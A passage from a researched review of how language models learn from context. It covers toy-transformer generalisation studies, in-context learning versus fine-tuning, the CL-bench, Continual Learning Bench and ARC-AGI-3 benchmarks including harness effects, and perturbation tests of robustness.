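The untrained region is smaller than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, because most of the surface lies close to the equator. In three dimensions, where the switch also came at around 120°, the cap covers 75%. The models generalized to tasks very different from any in training, but only after training on most of the space.

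The researchers then trained another 480 models, varying both the size of the cap and the number of tasks. Models trained on too few tasks memorised them. Models trained on many tasks from a small cap could learn new tasks only within that cap, and only those trained on many tasks from a large cap became general learners. Varying the number of layers from two to ten did not change the angle at which the switch happened. A similar switch appeared in yes-or-no classification and in some curved relationships.

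All the test tasks still had the same form as the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed after different kinds of change, such as new inputs or tasks at right angles to every training task. They suspect that too little variety in training explains the failures on new inputs. But they also cite transformers that had trained on diverse tasks and still largely failed when the relation between the examples and the answer changed.

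### Rare tasks and memorisation

In real pretraining text, a few subjects also take up much of the data, while a huge number of others appear rarely. Azizian and Hasan (2026) studied the effect of such "heavy tails" mathematically in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* They separated two sources of error: choosing the wrong task from the context, and performing worse on new tasks than on training tasks.

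Suppose each task is defined by a single slope. If the slopes in training follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the curve is about 270,000 times lower at slope 5 than at slope 0. With Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, it is only 87 times lower. A Bayesian learner that uses the *t*-distribution as its prior therefore needs much less evidence to accept that the slope is 5. This is why heavy tails make it easier to pick the right task when the tasks in use differ from those in training.

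The disadvantage is that any finite training set contains few of the extreme tasks, so success on that set predicts success on new tasks less reliably. Azizian and Hasan proved a bound on the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. Under certain conditions, the bound halves when the number of training tasks quadruples, but heavier tails make those conditions harder to meet. Their experiments on randomly fluctuating numerical sequences supported the predicted trade-off. The disadvantage is greatest when data is scarce, so it may matter less to a company training on much of the internet.

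Training data also affects whether a model uses its context at all. According to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), rare classes encourage a model to learn from context, but with enough training it can store the same information in its weights. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), a small network had to name the label of an item, and the context always contained a labelled copy of that item. The network could memorise the labels or look them up in the context. As the number of different items grew, it switched sharply to looking them up. Under a strong penalty on large attention weights, it gradually lost this ability with further training and fell back to chance.

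### Testing full-size models

Researchers who study full-size language models again face the problem of unknown training data. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (2024) found that a prompt with as few as 25 examples can bring out memorised training data. When examples improved a model's score, the score correlated strongly with the amount of memorised text they brought out.

Researchers can separate learning from memory by scrambling the examples they give a model. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (September 2026) tested models in six modalities, or kinds of data, on 100 tasks. The models received either correct input-output pairs or the same inputs matched with the wrong outputs. Accuracy rose with the number of correct pairs and stayed much flatter with scrambled ones, so the models were using the relation between input and output, not only picking up what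 an answer should look like.

*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports a similar test with false answers. Four or five false examples made little difference, but 40 cut accuracy by nearly half in one test. Enough examples can apparently outweigh what a model learned in training, which helps only when the examples are right.

### De Wynter's nine tasks

Another way to prevent models from relying on memorized text is to test them on data that looks nothing like ordinary text. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025, last revised February 2026), de Wynter gave language models nine tasks using generated strings of arbitrary symbols. For example, a model had to decide whether a string contained an even number of zeros, whether one string was another in reverse, or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. Eight tasks had yes-or-no answers. In the ninth, the model had to give the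 final balance of a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases.

He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples in the prompt, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task would score at most 95%. For comparison, he trained conventional methods, such as decision trees and small neural networks, on five of the tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best prompt, averaged over the language models, and of the best conventional method.

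| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |

The comparison puts the language models at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because the conventional methods trained on 2,000 examples. The language models did worse on some other tasks, scoring 63% on solving mazes and only 16% on calculating the vending machine's balance. A simple machine that reads its input once can find a pattern or check a path through a maze, yet the language models' scores on these two tasks were 31 percentage points apart.

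Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than the handful often considered enough. The wording of the instructions mattered less as the number of examples grew. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models started near zero on some tasks but came close to their normal scores with enough examples. The order of the examples also made little difference. GPT-4o did at least as well when every example had the answer "no", which is odd if the model is inferring a rule by comparing positive and negative cases.

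The models were more sensitive to a change in the data. De Wynter altered the probabilities that generated the test strings but kept the examples in the prompt the same. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples. It fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, which have the model write out its steps before answering, even though these prompts gave the best results on four of the nine tasks. The size of the drop varied a lot between models. The drop also became hard to see when he excluded answers in the wrong format, so part of the apparent failure to learn was a failure to follow the output instructions.

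De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is "mathematically a form of learning, albeit not a robust one". His summary on Microsoft's website is slightly more favorable, calling it effective but limited. His definition requires a learner to keep its error low on any distribution of test cases, whatever distribution its examples came from. This is stricter than the usual theory of learning from examples, which tests a learner on the distribution it learned from. The conventional methods also got worse under distribution shift on every task except counting zeros, and a standard that disqualified learners for this would also disqualify most of machine learning.

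De Wynter blames the weakness on autoregression, the production of text one token at a time, because the models became more alike as they were given more examples. But all four language models he tested work this way and have much else in common, so the experiment can't show that autoregression is the cause. It also excluded reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. He expects these to do better but still struggle with complex tasks and distribution shift.

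### Learning from context or by fine-tuning

If context is a weak way to learn, fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, might be a better one. Two controlled comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same material led to different conclusions.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages defined by grammars. One rule, for example, replaces a symbol with "987" half the time and "87" the other half. The researchers gave each model sample strings from a language without any instructions, then checked whether it assigned a higher probability to valid new strings than to strings with a single error. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

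With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more, with average scores for up to 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. A few models came close to their fine-tuned versions. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used. Even with the same grammar, it was worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining. On altered grammars, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the grammar closest to the original.

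Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught facts to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on what followed from them. In one dataset, the model learned descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". It was then given a description and had to pick the matching name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model made almost no mistakes. When it was fine-tuned on the dataset instead, its accuracy was near zero, because it tended to choose names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the question. Earlier researchers had named this failure the "reversal curse".

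In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on syllogisms, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Its advantage was smaller in a large set of documents about invented animals and objects, and it helped very little when the only fact given about a category was the larger category it belonged to. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right in that dataset, possibly because other facts in it pointed to the same answers.

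The two studies differ mainly in what they count as generalisation. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the right answer follows logically from the training material, whereas in those by Ghosh and colleagues, the original strings contain no evidence of how the researchers changed the grammar. A learner can't be expected to work out that change from the strings, so a tie on this test is weak evidence of how flexibly either method uses what it has learned.

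Models also learn differently with the two methods. Fine-tuning on "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the film title more likely after the name, but doesn't directly train the model to produce the name after the title. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to both parts and connect them using reasoning skills from pretraining. Those skills are less useful for meaningless strings, where the task is to learn a statistical pattern from many samples. Fine-tuning goes over the samples repeatedly (up to 50 times in the grammar study), while repeating them in the context made the results worse. The choice of words matters in both studies. In preliminary tests by Lampinen and colleagues, in-context learning on the celebrity data also got worse when nonsense words replaced the names.

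Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods. They had a model read the training data in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then fine-tuned it on the original data plus these additions. This largely removed the weakness of fine-tuning and in many cases beat in-context learning. The result suggests that the problem lies partly in the training examples and not only in storing knowledge in weights. It also makes it more plausible that a model could move what it learns from its context into its weights. But the experiment involved only one round of training on a prepared dataset, and did not test whether the model kept its earlier abilities over many rounds.

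### From toy tasks to frontier models

One conclusion from the positive results on small transformers also applies to frontier models: a transformer with fixed weights can sometimes learn a task absent from its training, as the work of von Oswald and colleagues also shows. The failures are weaker evidence about frontier models, because a small network trained on 64 tasks may fail where a model trained on a large share of the world's text might succeed.

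The thresholds don't carry over either. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages. Goddard and colleagues measured the distance between two tasks as an angle, but they say it is much less clear how to do this for more general problems. So we can't say whether a commercial model's training on tax law, for example, covers the equivalent of a 60° cap or a 150° cap. The experiments do give a reason to expect that more varied training will widen what a model can learn from its context, but that training a larger network on the same tasks may not.

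De Wynter's scores have aged more quickly. The models he tested came out in 2023 and 2024, and he allowed each a single call without the extended reasoning that later models use. His code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests on current systems. Newer models may not do better on every such test, since Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) was worse than Llama 2 (7 billion) at learning the artificial grammars from context. The reversal curse is better established, because researchers have found it in several models.

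In all these experiments, a model has to learn a rule or a body of facts from material that fits in one context. Byrnes's doubts are about months of study in which each new concept depends on earlier ones, and none of the experiments tests that.

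## Benchmarks of learning something new

The controlled experiments mostly used small networks or artificial material. Three benchmarks from 2026 put commercial models in situations closer to those a new employee faces. In CL-bench, a model reads a document about something it can't already know and has to apply it. In Continual Learning Bench, a system works through a series of related problems and should improve as it goes. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays a game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Continual Learning Bench is also abbreviated as CL-Bench, but different teams built the two benchmarks.

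### CL-bench: learning from a document

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, collected 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. One context describes the legal system of an invented country, another is the manual for a new product, and another contains measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from relying on pretraining, they invented material, altered real material, or chose subjects too obscure or recent for a model to know well. Inputs average about 10,000 tokens and never exceed 65,000, so they fit easily into a modern context window.

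The precautions worked. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them.

In one task, the model is given the documentation for a fictional drone company's software and must turn an operator's requests into commands. The operator wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demands that the model skip the safety checks with "force_launch_override", a command that isn't in the documentation. The model should refuse to use it and offer a safe sequence of commands instead, including the required request for airspace clearance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative left out the clearance request and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

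GPT-5.1 grades each answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements that the experts wrote for the task. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, they found more than 90% of them accurate. A model solves a task only if it meets every requirement, so Gemini failed the drone example, where it met two of the four. The average task has 16.6 requirements. A model with a 91% chance of meeting each of 16 requirements, independently of the others, would solve about 22% of such tasks.

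The ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%. Models did worst when they had to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of those tasks on average. They did much better at applying written regulations, where every model solved more than 29%. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5–10% with contexts over 32,000. Having GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

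Dou and colleagues did not test people. The experts who wrote the documents already know the answers, and outsiders may lack the background to understand the material. Without a human score, nobody can say how far 23.7% is below what a competent person would achieve after an hour with the same document. Even a careful professional would fail a task by forgetting one requirement in 16.

The researchers also sorted the failures by cause, and many failed answers had more than one. Depending on the model, 55–66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, 60–66% involved misusing it, and 33–46% involved breaking a formatting instruction. Stronger models tended to ignore less of the context but misused it about as often as weaker ones, so getting models to ignore less may solve only part of the problem.

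*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) looked more closely at what the models were missing. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. The paper separates requirements about what the answer states, such as which event is missing from a log, from requirements that the answer follow the document's own rules, such as marking a missing event with the exact words "Sequence_Gap_Warning". At least 55.4% of the requirements were about such local rules and 22.6% were about content, while the rest were unclear. The user's question gave no hint of most of these rules, but 95.5% of them could be traced to the context.

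This makes CL-bench partly a test of thoroughness. A model may understand an unfamiliar system well and still fail because it overlooked a convention on page 30. In Zhong and colleagues' results, models missed just one requirement in only 281 of roughly 1,470 failed tasks, and about five in the average failed task. These figures don't really support their stronger claim that most failures are near-misses.

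They also had the model list the document's rules before answering, then check and repair its draft, which raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%. None of 12 existing methods, most of which retrieve relevant passages or have the model criticise its own work, improved the score by more than one percentage point. The model's lists covered 94.4% of the rule-based requirements in the hidden rubrics. It could therefore find nearly all the rules when told to, but still failed more than 70% of the tasks.

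All ten models in the original test came out in 2025, and the 28.14% score also came from one of them, so these scores are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to documents with images and tested six models. The best scored 0.28 out of 1, but these six were not the strongest commercial models of the time.

### Continual Learning Bench: improving with experience

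*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system learns from experience, using 301 problems in six series. The system has to fix bugs in two software projects, track radio transmitters, estimate patients' survival from five medical studies, answer questions about a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales. The problems in each series share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience with early problems would help with later ones.

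The database series has 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews. The researchers made the database confusing on purpose. The table "g2_reviews" holds electronics reviews, the column "vrf" shows whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question. After question 20, one table gets a new name and electronics prices move to a new column, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

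A correct answer earns a reward of 1 − *q*/15, where *q* is the number of queries, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose the eighth question asks how many electronics purchases were verified. A system that remembers the earlier questions knows where to look and needs one query, for a reward of 0.93. If the same system starts from nothing and needs three queries, it earns 0.80. The difference, 0.13, is its gain:

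gain = reward with experience − reward without experience

The subtraction separates learning from ability. A system that solves every problem from scratch, but no better at the end than at the beginning, has a gain of zero however high its reward. Because the six series use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

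Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the 40 database questions when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept its experience. Without experience, it scored 8.20. Its normalised gain was therefore (22.05 − 8.20)/(40 − 8.20), or 43.6%.

The table shows the average over all six series for 8 of the 12 systems. "Full context" means the system keeps the whole history in its context for as long as it fits. With the notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, and ACE updates a playbook after every problem.

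| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
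| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full-context learning beats systems built to manage memory. It got the top score and won most comparisons that use the same model, but Mem0 equalled it with GPT-5.4, and the notepad gained slightly more with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, although the margins of error overlap. The results give little reason to think that a stronger model automatically learns more from experience, or that adding a memory system will compensate if it doesn't.

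In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems and included no models released since the summer. Its values differed slightly from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 was first at 24.1%, using either the full context or Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a clearly higher gain than the full context (22.4% against 18.9%), which further weakens the case against memory systems.

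The averages hide large differences between the series. Gains were large in tracking radio transmitters, many of which go silent for long periods. A system that keeps a list of every transmitter it has seen will beat one that reports only what it can detect now. Keeping old data also helps in sales forecasting, because each problem shows only one shop's sales for one year. The medical series is harder because each study measures different variables under different names and recruits an unrepresentative group of patients, so a system has to combine the studies into one picture of the disease. Almost no system learned anything useful there. This suggests that these systems benefit more from having old facts available than from working out what the facts have in common.

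Experience sometimes made a system worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (poker's unit of betting) over 120 hands when it treated each hand as new, but only 115 when it used a notepad. Asawa and colleagues often saw models adopt a wrong hypothesis early and keep it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Other models overreacted to the latest result. One concluded it had overestimated sales of a bed and made its next five-year forecast almost flat. After a slightly lower score, it concluded it had underestimated them and forecast growth of about 16% a year. In the medical series, an agent met patient groups that it couldn't identify from the current study. It had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it dismissed the groups as belonging to some other study and gave the same survival estimates for all 28.

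The percentages understate how well the systems did because the maximum reward is often out of reach. To earn all 40 points in the database series, a system would have to answer every question, even the first one, without querying a database it knows nothing about at the start, so even a perfect learner would fall short of 100%. The benchmark also has no human scores yet, though Snorkel AI is working on some. Each series has between 12 and 120 problems, which is closer to a few weeks in a job than to a career. Every system in the test has fixed weights, so the results can't be used to judge whether updating the weights would work better.

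### ARC-AGI-3: learning without instructions

The ARC-AGI benchmarks come from Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In his 2019 paper, a high level of skill is impressive only in relation to what the system needed to reach it. He considers how much it knew beforehand (its priors), how much experience it had with the task, and how different the test situations are from that experience, which he calls generalisation difficulty. For a given level of skill, his measure is roughly

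generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over many tasks. A chess program that needs millions of games to become good shows less intelligence by this measure than a person who becomes equally good after a few thousand. Chollet has long argued that pretraining mostly gives a language model patterns to retrieve and combine, and that models began to solve really new problems only when developers had them reason at length before answering.

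ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, tests whether a system can work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few examples. Early systems scored in the single digits. According to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the benchmark was almost saturated by the time its successor appeared in March 2026.

The new version replaces the puzzles with 135 games, some public and others held back for testing. A player sees a coloured grid and can take a limited set of actions, but gets no explanation of what they do or how to win. One game, for instance, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects can block one another. Each game has several levels, and what a player learns on one helps on the next.

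The score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it takes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains that it tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 20, a model that finishes in 40 actions is half as efficient as the baseline and gets less credit than one that finishes in 20. This penalises trying everything at random. The number of actions corresponds to "experience" in Chollet's measure, but only experience within the game. Computing costs don't affect the score.

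ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who failed, and about half of those who completed the level used more actions than the baseline.

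The best score rose quickly. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. On the same day, ARC Prize also gave Astra a score of 99.9% on the same games with a different harness.

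### How a harness changed the score

OpenAI had complained about the original harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move. The model could still read a record of its moves with short notes, but without that reasoning it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early observations, once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

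OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and when the history got too long, the model summarised it instead of losing the beginning (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in its own tests of Astra. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model from any company carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools for managing context, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. The reasoning effort in the table sets how much a model reasons before it acts.

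| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even without extra reasoning, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. At maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

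ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter doesn't suggest that the adapter contains information about the games. Other harnesses handle more of the problem-solving. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent, Tycho, that solved all the public games in July by having a program build and test an explicit model of each game. Anyone can study the public games, so this is weaker evidence of learning than a score on the hidden ones. Strands Agents, a company testing its own open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%.

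Astra's two scores measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. OpenAI objects that nobody uses its models that way. People also remember their reasoning from one move to the next when they play games. The higher score is more relevant to whether a language model with fixed weights can learn an unfamiliar game from its context, because the Standard harness removes part of that context.

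The Standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model can put what it has learned into notes. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, which recorded, for example, the positions and lengths of moving parts and a sequence of planned changes to them. Byrnes doubts that written notes can replace changes to the weights. His critics could cite Astra's 62.7% as evidence that notes can be useful, and he could reply that the notes preserved less than the retained reasoning did. Neither result is much evidence for or against his main claim, since a game like this takes far less learning than a new field of mathematics.

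The dispute does change how much progress can be inferred from the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large gain in less than two months, but the low scores from the spring now look less like proof that models couldn't learn, because some of the failure came from a harness that kept discarding what they had worked out. It is unclear how much, since Sol was still well short of a perfect score after OpenAI fixed both settings.

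ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general AI, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. Unlike most work, the games are short and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

### What the three benchmarks measure

| | CL-bench | Continual Learning Bench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | Facts, rules or procedures | Structure shared by a series of problems | Rules and goal of a game |
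| Where the model learns it | A document | Results of earlier problems | Its own experiments |
| What earns a high score | Meeting every requirement | Improving on the same system without experience | Completing levels in few actions |
| Human comparison | None | In preparation | About 500 people |
| Best result described here | 28.1% (July 2026) | 25.4% (June 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |

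The scores in the bottom row come from different models and scoring methods, so they don't show that models learn games well and documents badly. The CL-bench result is from GPT-5.1, which is much older than Astra. GPT-5.1 would probably have scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, as the newer GPT-5.5 did. CL-bench also gives no credit for an answer that meets 15 of 16 requirements, and no learner can reach the maximum score on Continual Learning Bench.

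But the tasks also differ in the feedback they give, which may matter more than the age of the models. In a game, a player who tries a wrong idea quickly and clearly sees it fail and can drop it on the next move. The medical series gives no scores between studies, so a system has to notice its own mistakes by comparing the evidence. CL-bench gives only the document. If learning depends on quick feedback, a model could master every game in ARC-AGI-3 and still do badly in jobs where the consequences of a decision take months to appear. Testing Astra on all three benchmarks would be a simple way to check whether it does.

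### Better learning or better preparation

A higher score on ARC-AGI-3 can mean that a model learns better, or that its developers trained it on tasks more like those in the test. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only the actions a model takes within a game, whereas Chollet's measure also accounts for what the model knew before. If a company trained a model on 10,000 generated grid games, the model would have already learned that such games tend to have keys, switches and patrols, so it would need fewer actions to find out which ones it was facing. Keeping the test games hidden stops a model from memorising their solutions, but still allows this kind of preparation.

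Models that could solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which suggests that their skill came from preparation for one format. But the harness explains part of the drop, and it mattered much less for puzzles that a model could solve in a single answer. The rapid rise in scores afterwards is also ambiguous, because Astra may have become better at exploring and forming hypotheses in general, or it may have had more practice at games.

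Continual Learning Bench offers more protection because it subtracts a model's reward without experience from its reward with experience, so preparation that helps equally in both conditions cancels out. For example, a model that already knew a lot about databases would earn a higher reward in both. Developers could still raise the gain by training a model in certain habits, such as writing down the meaning of every column it discovers. But that would be an improvement in learning, at least if the habit also helped with other kinds of work.

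CL-bench's test without documents rules out prior knowledge of the answers as an explanation for models' scores, but it doesn't rule out practice in following dense instructions. Zhong and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's score by a quarter without changing its weights, so an increase of that size doesn't require a model that learns better. Training models to look for hidden rules might produce a similar increase.

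Preparation matters a lot under Chollet's definition but much less under the occupational one, since practice on thousands of unfamiliar documents might be what makes a model useful in an office. The clearest evidence of better learning would be a high score on a new kind of test soon after its release, before any developer could prepare for it, in a harness that lets the model keep its reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 did not provide this evidence in March because its harness discarded the reasoning. By September, developers had had almost six months to study the format.

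## Perturbation tests of robustness

In a perturbation test, if a model scores much lower on the altered tasks than on the originals, its original score overstated how well it would do at real work, where the details of tasks vary constantly.

### Measuring the loss

Testers run the same model in the same harness on matched pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. If *C* is the score on the clean tasks and *P* the score on the perturbed ones, then

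relative loss = 100(*C* − *P*)/*C*

A model that solves 64 of 100 clean tasks and 48 of the altered ones has a loss of 100 × (64 − 48)/64 = 25%. This is a net figure, so the model may have failed the altered versions of 20 tasks it had solved and solved the altered versions of 4 it had failed. The same model would score 0.75 on the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, *P*/*C*.

Dividing the drop in score by *C* can change which model looks more robust. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) ran four models on 4,473 altered tests at five levels of severity. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on the unaltered tests to 65% at the highest level, while the much weaker phi4-mini fell from 72% to 41%. Phi4-mini lost slightly fewer percentage points (31 against 33) but a larger share of its original score (43% against 34%).

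A loss of accuracy is easiest to interpret when the change leaves the problem intact. If a model fails because someone replaced a word with a synonym, the fault is clearly the model's. If someone deletes a figure that the task requires, or inserts a false one, the task becomes harder for anybody, and the model has to notice the defect and look elsewhere or ask. In the test of the four models, accuracy fell only gradually over the first four levels, then steeply at the fifth, which included questions with impossible premises. Every model failed nearly all of those questions.

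### From Marcus to *The Illusion of Thinking*

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, predicted such failures long before large language models existed. R&D World reports that he considers the problem structural: neural networks often go wrong on cases unlike their training, a point he says he first made in 1998. In a paper that year, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network tended to answer 1110, because the part that produced the last digit had only learned to produce 0. People who see the same examples infer that the output equals the input.

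Marcus's argument implies that more training data will move the boundary between success and failure without removing it. It doesn't establish where that boundary lies for a model trained on much of the internet, and Goddard and colleagues showed experimentally that transformers can handle tasks far outside their training range if the training was varied enough. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, agrees with Marcus that current models are uneven. He told an interviewer in 2026 that general AI would be uneven too, but that even its weak spots would be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer.

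Researchers at Apple tested language models for this weakness in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and each model's score varied with the numbers used. Scores fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the score of the worst-affected model by about 65 percentage points and that of o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, by about 17. Part of the drop may come from a reasonable assumption that the added clause matters, since nearly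 every detail in a school problem does.

Another paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), made puzzles larger while keeping their rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they began to reason less, although their token limits allowed more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made little difference.

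One critic of the design, Alex Lawsen, pointed out in a short reply written with Anthropic's Claude that the models had to write out every move. At about ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the models could produce at most 64,000. When he asked models for a program that generates the moves instead, they did well. He also noticed that one of the other puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution with six or more pairs. The paper had counted models as failing when they didn't solve those versions.

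These objections account for the failures on the largest puzzles, but not for those at around ten disks, where the limit is several times the length of the whole solution. Even those failures may come from a tiny chance of error at each of a thousand moves, a problem that affects all long tasks, rather than from an inability to reason.

Some harmless changes have little effect on more recent models. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released in 2026 on science problems. Replacing a term with an equivalent one early in the problem, such as "vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid", lowered scores by about 3.4 percentage points on average, and changing the units lowered them by about 3.7. Irrelevant material can still be a serious problem. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of missing, incorrect and superfluous information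 in long professional tasks from banking, consulting and law. Superfluous information harmed performance most, even though the agent still had every fact it needed.

### Rewording and faulty tools

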